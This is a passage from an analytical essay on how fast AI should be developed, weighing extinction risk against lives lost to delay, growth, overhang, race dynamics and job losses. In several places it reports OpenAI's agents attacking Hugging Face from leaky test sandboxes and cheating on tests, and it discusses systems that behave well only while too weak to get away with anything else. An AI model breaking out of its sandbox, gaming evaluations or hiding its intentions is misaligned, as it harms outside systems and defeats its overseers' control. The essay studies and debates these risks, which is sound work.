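Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 80% should launch AI immediately if safety work is useless, because waiting wouldn't reduce the risk. If safety work is very effective, she should wait less than two years, since most of the risk will be gone by then. The longest waits are justified when safety work is moderately effective, so that the risk falls slowly but still enough to justify the deaths that occur during the delay.

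These waits are probably too short for brief delays. Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year because it gives an average of 40 more years of life. But the world's population is fairly young, and only about 0.7% of people will die in the next year. With Bostrom's rate, a year's delay would have to cut Ben's risk by about 2.4 percentage points, which is more than his entire 2% risk, so he would switch to favoring speed. Bostrom's rate is more reasonable for long delays, since the people alive today will die at a faster rate as they age.

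Bostrom also considers what happens if safety work speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. Safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until AGI exists, then removes it at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for another year. The best plan is to pause for about nine months once AGI exists. If developers could also choose how fast to reach AGI, the best plan would be to get there immediately and pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice resembles Musk's suggestion that research should continue while companies limit what they release.

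However, this plan assumes that a finished system is safe until its developer launches it, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a much more capable system could cause a catastrophe from inside a laboratory, building it sooner would bring forward the danger as well as the safety research.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Almost all of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from longer lives, whereas the economist Charles Jones starts with income. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones supposes that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g but creates a risk δ of extinction in each year that people use it. After T years, consumption c has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To simplify the mathematics, Jones treats all the growth and risk as arriving at once, after which the survivors stay at the new level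 of consumption.

Society then chooses T to make e^(−δT) × u(c) as large as possible, where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c. Let u′(c) be the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. Using AI for a little longer loses well-being at the rate δ × u(c), because everyone might die, and adds it at the rate g × c × u′(c), because the survivors are richer. People should stop when the loss equals the gain:

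u(c) / [c × u′(c)] = g/δ

In Jones's model, people should use AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate AI brings divided by the annual risk of catastrophe. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 in the United States, where consumption per person is around $40,000, so a year of life is now worth about 6 years of consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, people should use it until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption.

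How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. If it is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The ratio is then 6 + ln c, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, or when consumption has risen about 55-fold. At 10% growth this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a one-third chance of extinction.

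If relative risk aversion is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c and the ratio is 7c − 1. The ratio reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so people stop once they are 57% richer, which takes about 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. The result differs because well-being is 6 at today's consumption and can never exceed 7, however rich people become, so even infinite wealth wouldn't justify a large risk.

Jones's second model includes the possibility that AI lengthens life. Society faces the extinction risk once, when it adopts AI, and the break-even rule gives the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and in the more hopeful version the death rate halves, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

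| Relative risk aversion | First model: years of AI use | First model: total extinction risk | Second model: highest risk worth taking for growth alone | Second model: highest risk worth taking if lives also double in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the second model) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a relative risk aversion of 2, total well-being is 325 units without AI, 342 with faster growth, and 458 with faster growth and longer lives. The break-even existential risk is 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%, for growth alone and 1 − 325/458, or 29%, with longer lives. Extra consumption is worth less to the rich than to the poor, but the value of extra years of life doesn't level off in the same way. Jones writes that lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units".

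A person who expects fast AI to cure most diseases can justify a much larger risk of extinction than one who wants it mainly because it would make people richer. The second person can justify only a small risk, unless she thinks extra wealth remains unusually valuable as people get richer. Amodei's hope that AI could cure most major diseases within a decade is therefore a stronger reason to accept danger than any forecast of economic growth. But he has more reason to slow down if weaker AI could enable much of that medical progress. Bostrom also recognizes that if effective treatments for aging came first, people could reasonably wait longer for superintelligence.

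Jones's first model includes no safety research, so waiting doesn't make AI less dangerous. He mentions that it may be best to delay until the risk has fallen. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extends the model to allow for pauses. The original results contained a coding error, and corrected code released in August 2025 produced cases where a pause was best.

### Future generations

Ana's case for speed depends on counting only people who are alive today. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) also counts everyone who might live in the future, and concludes that safety matters far more than speed. An advanced civilization could settle other star systems and support enormous numbers of people. On Bostrom's most cautious estimate, each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives.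 He still put safety first because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people might change the date of settlement by only years or decades.

Suppose the future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, and so would an extra percentage point of extinction risk. Bostrom used this kind of arithmetic to conclude that removing one point of existential risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years. A one-year delay would need to reduce the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. Ana thinks it would reduce the risk by 0.2 points. If she came to care equally about all future people, she should want to wait, even if her beliefs about AI stayed the same.

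Bostrom's two papers are consistent. He already said in the 2003 paper that someone who cares mainly about existing people has to balance the danger of extinction against the danger that those people will die of old age first. The 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works through that view and leaves the view that also counts future people for later. In a note to its readers, Bostrom warns them not to "fixate" on the specific numbers and says that a full judgement would need other considerations. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his says he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. Quoting his 97% as his overall verdict on AI would therefore be a mistake.

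In Jones's model, caring more about the future can justify taking more risk. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, giving the future more weight lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% (with a relative risk aversion of 2). If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises that limit from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer and the population would keep growing as fewer people died. But Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, while Bostrom compares having it sooner with having it later. If AI is only delayed, future generations could still get the longer lives, so a person who cares about them need not accept a 91% risk if waiting could lower it.

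### Could faster growth make humanity safer?

Someone who cares only about preventing extinction may still have a reason to want faster AI progress, because nuclear weapons and engineered viruses would remain dangerous if AI stopped improving. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs these dangers against the danger of launching AGI and finds that a risk of a few percent from AGI could be a rational gamble for humanity. In such a model, waiting is worthwhile only while it raises the chance of a safe launch faster than other threats lower the chance of surviving until then. Ana makes the same kind of comparison, but with ordinary deaths in place of extinction from other causes.

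In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner give two reasons why faster technological progress in general could make a catastrophe less likely over the whole of history, even if it raised the danger in the short run.

One reason faster progress could lower the risk is that people would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology. In Goff's (2025) graph of risk over time, the area under the curve represents the total danger, and faster progress squeezes the curve into fewer years. Suppose a society has to pass through a stage with an extinction risk of 0.5% a year. The chance of extinction is about 18% if the stage lasts 40 years and about 10% if it lasts 20.

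The other reason is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk might therefore rise as a society develops and fall once it is rich enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the Kuznets curve in economics, which describes a similar rise and fall in inequality. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually positive and could be high.

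This argument is a good correction to the idea that standing still is safe, but a weaker case for hurrying AI in particular. Faster progress shrinks the area under the curve only if it leaves the danger in each year unchanged. That is plausible for what writers on existential risk call a state risk, such as the danger of living with nuclear weapons, which lasts as long as the weapons exist. The danger of first launching a superintelligence is mainly a transition risk, which comes from the change itself. People face it once however fast they get there, and may be less prepared if they hurry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise total risk if it directly adds to the danger, or if policy fails badly enough.

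Their main result is also about speeding up all technology together, including the kinds that protect people. A company that builds stronger AI models doesn't automatically speed up vaccines or methods for controlling AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) says that several years of differential technological development, meaning faster work on protective technologies than on dangerous ones, could be valuable if transformative AI is near. A critic in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* similarly proposes spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the rate of growth. The same critic thinks the case for acceleration probably fails if the peak of risk is very high, as it might be with AGI. But a high peak defeats the argument only if extra time would lower it, because a society that has to cross the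 peak anyway may still do better to cross quickly.

The expected rise in safety spending may not happen either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that countries could fail to coordinate, and that people might never take the necessary measures if an AI's values became fixed before they noticed the danger. Wealth would then be little help, since the people who wanted to spend it on safety might no longer be in control.

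### Who agreed to the gamble?

A heart patient decides for herself whether to have surgery, but a company that launches superintelligence makes the decision for billions of people, including children and people who have never heard of the company. The company doesn't have their permission just because the launch would raise average life expectancy. Most people would object to a surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient, even if the operation improved her chances.

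The people at risk also have different interests. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one. Jones likewise finds that people with little to spend have more reason to gamble on growth than rich people do. No single launch date will suit everyone. Binder adds that selfish actors should accept larger risks than would be good for humanity, because they value their own survival and give no weight to later generations.

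A supporter of speed can answer that people will also die because of a delay they never agreed to. An 85-year-old woman who would accept a 20% risk for the chance to live another century hasn't agreed to die while researchers make AI safer for her grandchildren. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats waiting as harmless. But many people think it is worse to impose a new danger on someone than to fail to save her from an existing one. On that view, a company that deploys AI quickly needs a stronger justification than the campaigners who ask it to wait.

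People's opinions don't always match their interests. The mathematician Olle Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than a younger man. Yet in *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the accelerationist position "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom acknowledges that people may disagree about the danger or care about others, so we can't assume that the elderly want to hurry, and we have to ask people what risk they would accept.

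The lack of public consent is an objection to acting on Ana's view, but not to holding it. She can believe that an early launch would be best for existing people and that no company has the right to make that decision without a public mandate.

### How much should anyone trust the numbers?

Jones illustrates his model with annual risks of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up". At 1% with log utility, society uses AI for 40 years. At 2%, growth divided by risk is only 5, which is less than the current value of a year of life, so society should stop immediately. Nobody can estimate the danger accurately enough to choose between those two policies.

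The effect of a year's delay on the risk may be even harder to estimate than the risk itself. Ana could guess the risk if AI arrives now and the risk if it arrives a year later, then subtract one from the other. If each guess could be wrong by five percentage points, a difference of 0.7 points means little, though the errors might partly cancel because someone who overestimates one risk may also overestimate the other. She could also estimate the difference directly, for example by asking what safety researchers would do with the extra time and how often such work has succeeded, since there is some evidence on both.

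A rough calculation can still help show why two people disagree. If Ana and Ben compare only their p(doom) figures, they will conclude that Ana should be more cautious. They also need to discuss how much safety work can achieve in a year. The calculation is much less useful for setting a launch date, because none of these models is precise enough to justify accepting a 19% risk but rejecting a 21% risk.

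### The value of waiting to learn

Delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make AI any safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is while they can still choose whether to deploy it. This matters because extinction can't be undone. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when some of its harms are irreversible.

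Suppose that the risk is either 2% or 50%, with equal probability, and that a year of testing would reveal which. The average risk is 26%, below Jones's break-even risk of 29%, so launching now is better than never launching. On a scale where a successful launch is worth 100 and a future without AI is worth 71, launching now is worth 74 on average. If people test first and launch only if the risk is 2%, the average is (98 + 71)/2, or 84.5. Even after a deduction of 0.7% for deaths during the year, waiting is clearly better. Testing helps because it lets people avoid launching when the risk is 50%, even though it doesn't reduce the risk in either case.

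Testing has no such value for someone who would make the same decision whatever the result. If her break-even risk is 97%, she would launch even at a 50% risk, so learning the true risk wouldn't help her choose between launching and giving up AI for good. It could still help her decide how long to spend making the system safer.

Bostrom models that second use of testing. In his model, researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and they launch when the results are good enough. The tests are imperfect, so a dangerous system sometimes passes. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and safety work removes 5% of the risk a year until then. Testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, AGI already exists. Testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because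 good results let developers launch sooner, and the risk at launch rises slightly. Being able to learn from tests is therefore a reason to test before launching, but it doesn't always favor a long delay.

It also requires developers to act on what they learn. Bostrom points out that testing is valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their plans when a system fails.

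## What reasons do people give for moving fast or slowly?

Ana and Ben are invented, and hardly anyone in the real dispute argues by multiplying probabilities. People who argue publicly hold roughly five positions, two of which don't fit the usual division between optimists and pessimists.

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) calls for deliberately accelerating technological development and lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. Yann LeCun likewise isn't worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Forlini's (2026) *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. By contrast, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) commits the company to act as if the risks were existential, but also to keep releasing stronger systems.

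Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, want nobody to build superintelligence. Soares defends their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026), an interview with the Brazilian business magazine Exame. In December 2025, the American senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centers to give democracy time to catch up and to spread the gains beyond the richest 1%. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* for speeding up technologies that protect people and taking more care with AI.

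| Position | Holder | Source | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, because catastrophe is unlikely | Marc Andreessen; Yann LeCun on the danger | Andreessen, 2023; Forlini, 2026 | AI is a tool under human control, and delay costs lives |
| Fast, although catastrophe is possible | OpenAI | OpenAI, 2023 | People learn to manage AI by using it in stages |
| Slow, because of catastrophe | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Their 2025 book; Exame, 2026 | Nobody can control superintelligence, and there would be no second try |
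| Slow, because of jobs and inequality | Bernie Sanders | His moratorium call, December 2025 | Workers need time and a share of the gains |
| Fast diffusion, slower frontier | Vitalik Buterin | *My techno-optimism*, 2023 | Protection should arrive before danger |

Most of them have more than one reason. Sanders has also warned that people could lose control of AI, and OpenAI has obvious commercial reasons to move fast, in addition to the ones it states publicly.

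### Disagreement about the danger itself

Andreessen comes close to the usual picture of a pure optimist. His investment firm, a16z, sums up his June 2023 essay with the promise that AI won't "kill us all, take our jobs, or otherwise ruin society". AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his argument that the fear of AI killing us rests on a "category error". He argues that animals fight to survive because they evolved to, and he sees no reason for AI to want to survive, since it didn't evolve.

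Soares thinks training can produce dangerous goals without evolution. He told Exame that AI systems learn tendencies and don't simply follow instructions. Developers train them on hundreds of millions of hard problems, and the systems absorb whatever behavior helps solve those problems, including cheating and gathering resources. In his view, a much more capable AI could destroy people without hating them, just by competing with them for the same resources.

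The Hugging Face attack is some evidence for Soares's account of training. Mother Jones cites it as an example of AI systems putting a good test score ahead of what their designers wanted. But cheating on a test doesn't show that a system wants to survive or would kill for resources, so the attack supports only the early steps of his argument.

LeCun blames the people who ran the test. He told Forlini that the agents did exactly what their developers had asked, inside "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (closed environments meant to keep a program away from real systems), and that such incidents are "totally preventable". He may well be right, but preventable accidents still happen, and OpenAI didn't build a good sandbox even though it had every reason to. To have "zero concerns", LeCun must also assume that developers will fix their sandboxes before their systems become much more capable.

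Andreessen's manifesto also says that if slowing AI down leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, those deaths are a form of murder. Like Bostrom, he counts the deaths during a delay, but he leaves out the risk that the delay might reduce. Fortune (2023) objected by asking whether anyone wanted to slow AI in medicine and raising the lives AI could end. The first objection is weaker than it looks, since a pause in training general-purpose models could hold back medical tools built on them. The second is harder for Andreessen to answer, because his accusation of murder makes sense only if the danger is negligible or delay wouldn't reduce it, and his manifesto doesn't argue for either.

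Soares stresses the "if" in the title of his book with Yudkowsky, although the two are often taken to claim certainty. He compares the situation to a bus heading for a cliff. A tree might catch it on the way down, but sensible passengers stop the bus before they discuss the odds. Soares spent about a decade trying to align AI with human intentions, and the book marks his loss of faith in a technical solution. He thinks today's systems are safe only because they would fail if they tried to destroy humanity, and that once they could succeed, nobody could learn from the mistake. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* similarly argues that AI's abilities are growing much faster than anyone's understanding of how to control it.

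Stopping would harm people who are dying of diseases that advanced AI could cure, and the comparison with a bus leaves this out. But these writers don't need to show how much safer a year's delay would make AI, because if the chance of extinction is high enough, launching is wrong even by Bostrom's rule for existing people. They do need to defend a very high estimate of that chance, and little of the evidence from present systems bears directly on it.

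### Why hurry towards a danger?

OpenAI took a less extreme position than either of these in 2023. It warned of misuse, "drastic accidents" and disruption to society, but said the benefits of AGI were too great for society to give it up forever. That is a reason to build AGI at some point, but not to hurry.

Four further arguments for moving fast all try to show that delay would reduce the danger very little or even increase it. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023) developed several of them more fully than OpenAI had, then rejected them. He begins with the complaint that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that they shorten the time left for safety research. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031 in roughly a year. If both dates were right, safety researchers had lost 12 of their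 20 years, though Alexander thought the forecasters had overreacted. Defenders of speed have to show that moving fast gains something more valuable than the lost years.

### Compute overhang

In a footnote to OpenAI's 2023 statement, Altman gave compute overhang as one reason he thought AGI would be safer if it came soon and then improved slowly. A compute overhang is a stock of unused computing power. For example, if governments stopped companies from training larger models while factories kept making better chips, this stock would grow, and a company could use it all at once when the pause ended.

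Suppose the computing power available for one training run grows fourfold a year. Without a pause, developers can train a model with 4 times today's computing power after one year and 16 times after two. If a two-year pause stops training but not the growth in available computing power, they go straight to the model with 16 times. The strongest model arrives on the same date either way, so the pause doesn't bring the danger forward. People lose a year in which they could have studied and got used to the model in between. In exchange, safety researchers get a second year with the model they already have.

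Alexander applies the argument to algorithms as well as chips. If researchers find the easy improvements now, later progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow, expensive and easy to notice. If they stop, the first AI that is somewhat smarter than people might find those improvements itself and become far smarter before anyone could respond.

The overhang argument depends on progress catching up quickly after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looks for this pattern elsewhere and concludes "No". Land speed records showed it partly and briefly, and the United States Navy between the world wars showed only a superficial resemblance. Defenders can fairly reply that the lack of precedents proves little, because governments have rarely frozen a technology while its main ingredient kept improving, but that leaves the argument supported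 only by theory.

A more practical objection is that a pause could apply to chips as well as training. Soares wants governments to locate and monitor all advanced chips, which would make it much harder to use a hidden stock. Even a pause on training alone would probably reduce demand for new chips, though companies would still want them to run existing models.

Events since 2023 have counted against the idea that moving fast now makes progress slower later. Mother Jones points out that recent gains came alongside huge infusions of money and computing power. Companies' success attracted money for more computers, which eased the limit they would have faced if they had used up the better algorithms on a fixed supply of computers.

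There is also some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported after 11 weeks at Anthropic that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic withheld the most important data, and OpenAI, whose own research included richer data, found only a small increase on a similar measure. If METR is right, fast development before 2026 didn't lead to slower progress towards the dangerous stage, but I wouldn't make a stronger claim than that from redacted evidence.

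The overhang argument is a good reason to include chips in a pause. It is a much weaker reason not to have one.

### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI argued that planning for AGI requires experience with deployed systems, so a company should release a somewhat stronger system, watch what goes wrong, correct it and release the next. This would let voters and lawmakers see what AI can do while mistakes still do little harm, and society would avoid having only one chance to get it right. The company added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

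Alexander noticed that this argument, as written, supports a slower schedule than OpenAI's. A company that took it seriously would release one system, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was already preparing GPT-4. The safety researchers Alexander spoke to already had as much work as they could handle. One said the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

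OpenAI could answer that full adaptation takes decades and its rivals won't wait. But then its case for moving fast would depend on the argument about rivals.

It is harder to say whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. Soares objects that a control method can pass every test on systems too weak to do serious harm and still fail on the first one strong enough to do it. A defender can reply that each system is decent evidence about the next if the next is only slightly stronger. Both could be right about different failures. Early testing would catch a poorly built sandbox but might miss a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to get away with anything else.

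Gradual release could also help by frightening people early enough to act. In what Alexander calls the fire alarm argument, an early system does something alarming, perhaps killing a few people, and governments act years before a worse one exists. Something similar happened in 2026, though no one was killed. According to Persuasion, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April because it could carry out cyberattacks, and the Trump administration responded with voluntary reviews of models before release. When Anthropic released a weaker version, the administration used export controls to bar foreigners from using it.

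So governments can respond to a warning, but this one came from a model the public didn't have. The Hugging Face attack also happened during a test. In both cases people learned from building and testing a system, which they could have done without selling it.

Some people expect the real warning to be much worse. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, the physicists Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who have advised the American government on AI, predict an incident that kills people. Jeremie Harris's example is a month-long power cut that affects 93 million people and kills two million. A plan that relies on a warning of that size fails badly, because it starts only after many people have died.

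The argument also depends on companies releasing what they build. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to increasingly withhold their most capable systems. One described a middle course in which a company trains a cheaper model to imitate its best one and sells only the imitation. The public would then be adapting to a less capable system than the one that mattered.

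People also disagree about what counts as "gradual" deployment. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that OpenAI later described its decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the staged release of GPT-2 was already gradual. If people can use the same principle to justify both holding a model back and regretting that decision, the principle can't settle how fast to deploy.

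### A careful developer in the lead

Alexander's version of the race argument is that a company can use its lead only once, so careful developers should go at full speed until they need the time for safety research. Suppose they are two years ahead of careless developers. If they stop for two years now, safety researchers get two more years with today's chatbots, and the careless developers catch up. If they wait to stop until AI is nearly dangerous, researchers get two years with systems that could help design weapons. Alexander considers the later two years more valuable.

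This works only if the careless developers won't stop, and the careful ones keep their lead and use it for safety when needed.

Leads in AI have been too short for a developer to spend two years on safety research and stay ahead. Alexander recalls that DeepMind once thought it was ahead and OpenAI caught up, and that within months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Leads were still short by November 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on one general index of ability and trailed by three points on another.

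People usually reply that the lead that matters is over China, not over another American company. If so, the American companies could slow down together and give up much less. They have at least begun to discuss how. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* describes OpenAI's proposal to measure the pace of progress by perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, which falls as models improve. OpenAI published its own record and asked other developers to do the same, but nobody has yet agreed on a limit to the pace.

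Soares thinks a deal between the United States and China would be enough. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so he wants both countries to treat the chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring. Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to confirm that China has stopped.

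Harris is probably right about the present, so the claim that rivals won't stop is the best-supported premise in the race argument. It is also partly self-fulfilling, because each developer who cites rivals as a reason to continue gives those rivals a reason to do the same. The shortage of ways to check on China is a reason to develop some, which doesn't require building models faster.

I am least confident in the premise that the leader will stop. OpenAI's charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. The charter's example of "close" was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander called this a great start but asked who would decide whether the chance was better than even, or whether the rival was safety-conscious. The money involved has since grown. Anthropic was going public in November 2026, and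 shareholders who bought a company for its lead are unlikely to want it to give that lead up.

### Protection from other dangers

Andreessen lists pandemics, car crashes and deaths from friendly fire among the problems AI could fix. Binder gives the serious version of this argument in a model where waiting for safer AI prolongs people's exposure to everything else that could kill them.

For speed to make people safer, AI would soon have to remove more danger than it adds. The protection would also have to depend on stronger models, or there would be no reason to hurry frontier development. Some of the best protection doesn't depend on them. By November 2026 the United States had a national policy for screening orders of synthetic genetic material, as Mowshowitz noted, and a laboratory supplier can check an order against a list of dangerous sequences without superintelligence. A supporter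 of speed can reply that screening orders won't produce a vaccine against a virus nobody has seen, and that specialized tools for biology may depend on progress in general models. That reply is strong for vaccines but weak for protection delayed by a lack of funding or legislation.

Mother Jones describes frontier models as superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. But computers can check a proof, while a drug still has to be tested on people, so results in mathematics don't tell us how soon AI will make anyone safer. Computer security is a better test because AI has already changed it, bringing new dangers and new protections at the same time. Mythos alarmed the American government in April. In November, Mowshowitz reported another rise in computer failures. The affected organizations blamed most of them on AI overloading their systems or on hurried repairs, not on attacks.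 If they were telling the truth, defensive work was itself causing some of the failures.

### Defensive acceleration

Buterin argues for choosing which technologies to speed up. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10% and thought AI was fundamentally different from earlier inventions because it could replace humans as the most intelligent beings on the planet. He still wanted most technology to move faster. He called his view "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential.

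Buterin's test is whether a technology makes it easier to protect people than to attack them. Vaccines, cleaner indoor air, and software that programmers can mathematically prove to be free of certain flaws all meet it, as do tools that help people check what they read without giving a central authority the power to decide what is true. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he added that if legal liability didn't keep AI safe enough, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

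Narayanan supports some of the same policies but not slowing AI down. In slides for the World Bank, he recommends that governments "promote diffusion, not innovation" and invest in what becomes more valuable as machines take over tasks, such as worker training and open data. He opposes efforts to keep powerful AI in few hands because he thinks they would make the eventual shocks more sudden. His reasoning resembles the overhang argument, but it concerns know-how rather than chips.

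Both camps tend to overlook how much value in existing AI systems is still unused, which is a reason to spread those systems quickly while slowing the frontier. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the personal computer took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. If AI takes even half as long, businesses could spend years getting more out of today's models even if the frontier stood still. But those gains wouldn't help patients whose diseases no current model can help to cure.

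Defensive tools are hard to separate from offensive ones. A program that finds flaws in software is useful to whoever runs it first, so its effect depends on who gets it and how quickly defenders can repair the flaws. Developers can give defenders early access, but they can't limit the program to defensive uses.

In Field and colleagues' interviews, financial pressure was the most common reason given for expecting companies to release their best models. A startup founder said that AI companies need to raise "another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue to get it.

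In the short run, diffusion and frontier development compete for scarce chips. Fast diffusion might therefore slow frontier development this year but fund faster development in two years, which isn't what Buterin wants.

A rule could keep extra revenue from speeding up the growth of new models, which the market doesn't do. OpenAI suggested in 2023 that the leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the computing power for new models grows. Under such a limit, extra revenue would have to go to serving customers, safety work or shareholders. Investors would probably pay less for a company limited in this way, so the companies have a reason to resist, and someone would need to check that they complied.

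The rule would be hardest to apply inside AI companies. A hospital that adopts a model is only contributing to diffusion, but a developer that adopts its own model may use it to build a better one. Many OpenAI employees already use AI worth tens of thousands of dollars a day in their work, according to Mother Jones. I think diffusion and frontier development can be separated, but only by a limit that covers what developers do with their own systems.

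### Slowing AI to protect workers

People who think extinction from AI is science fiction can still want AI slowed because they think it may eliminate jobs faster than people can find new ones, while the gains go mostly to those who own it.

People usually cite the Industrial Revolution as the precedent. It made later generations far richer, but its effects look worse when examined decade by decade, according to an article for the IMF (2025). The spinning jenny of the 1760s made yarn cheaper, which increased the demand for weavers and raised their wages. Then machines took over the weaving too, and weavers who were ruined in middle age did not live to share in the later prosperity.

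When AI replaces jobs more slowly, employers can rely on retirements instead of layoffs. Suppose an office has 100 workers and three retire each year. If AI removes 20 of the jobs over five years, four have to go each year, so the employer must lay people off even if it stops hiring. If the same 20 jobs disappear over ten years, retirements more than cover the cuts. This still harms the young people who would have been hired, but that is easier to adjust to than losing a career at 55.

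Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate nearly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. LeCun responded, in Business Today's *'Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...'*, that people should ignore AI researchers on this subject, including himself, and listen to economists. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expect slower change than Amodei does, though they disagree widely with one another.

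Andreessen sees no reason to slow down. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because their time is limited. He concludes that free markets guarantee high employment whatever machines can do. But the principle doesn't guarantee a decent wage. If plentiful AI can do an hour's bookkeeping for 50 cents, nobody will pay a human much more for the same work.

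Most economists who worry about displaced workers would still rather compensate them than delay the technology. Suppose AI saves the customers of accounting firms $100 billion a year and costs accountants $30 billion in wages. A one-year ban protects the $30 billion but gives up the $100 billion. If the government instead allows the change and taxes the customers to repay the accountants in full, the customers are still $70 billion better off. Even without a ban, the technology may spread quite slowly. Rinehart (2026) testified to the United States Senate that farmers in the Wheat Belt adopted tractors in the 1920s, but those in the Corn Belt took another two decades.

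Transfers work only if the government pays them, and pays the right people. *Inefficient Automation* (2022), by the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, studies what happens if it can't. In the model, displaced workers need time to find new work and can't borrow enough to live on meanwhile, and employers ignore this when they decide how quickly to automate. If the government has no good way to fill the gap, it should slow automation there, even if it doesn't care about inequality. So the choice between transfers and delay depends as much on whether the government can get money to displaced workers as on anything about AI.

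Different concerns also call for slowing different things. Workers lose their jobs when employers adopt AI, so the job-based argument is mainly against fast adoption. A tax on automation would fit that argument better than a pause in training, but it would slow the adoption that Buterin and Narayanan want to speed up. Sanders's moratorium on data centers would slow both training and everyday use, which suits someone who fears both catastrophe and job loss but is broader than necessary for someone who fears only one.

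Supporters of speed who say that transfers are better than delay should also support the transfers. But Andreessen writes that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state".

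## What do AI researchers believe about speed and harm?

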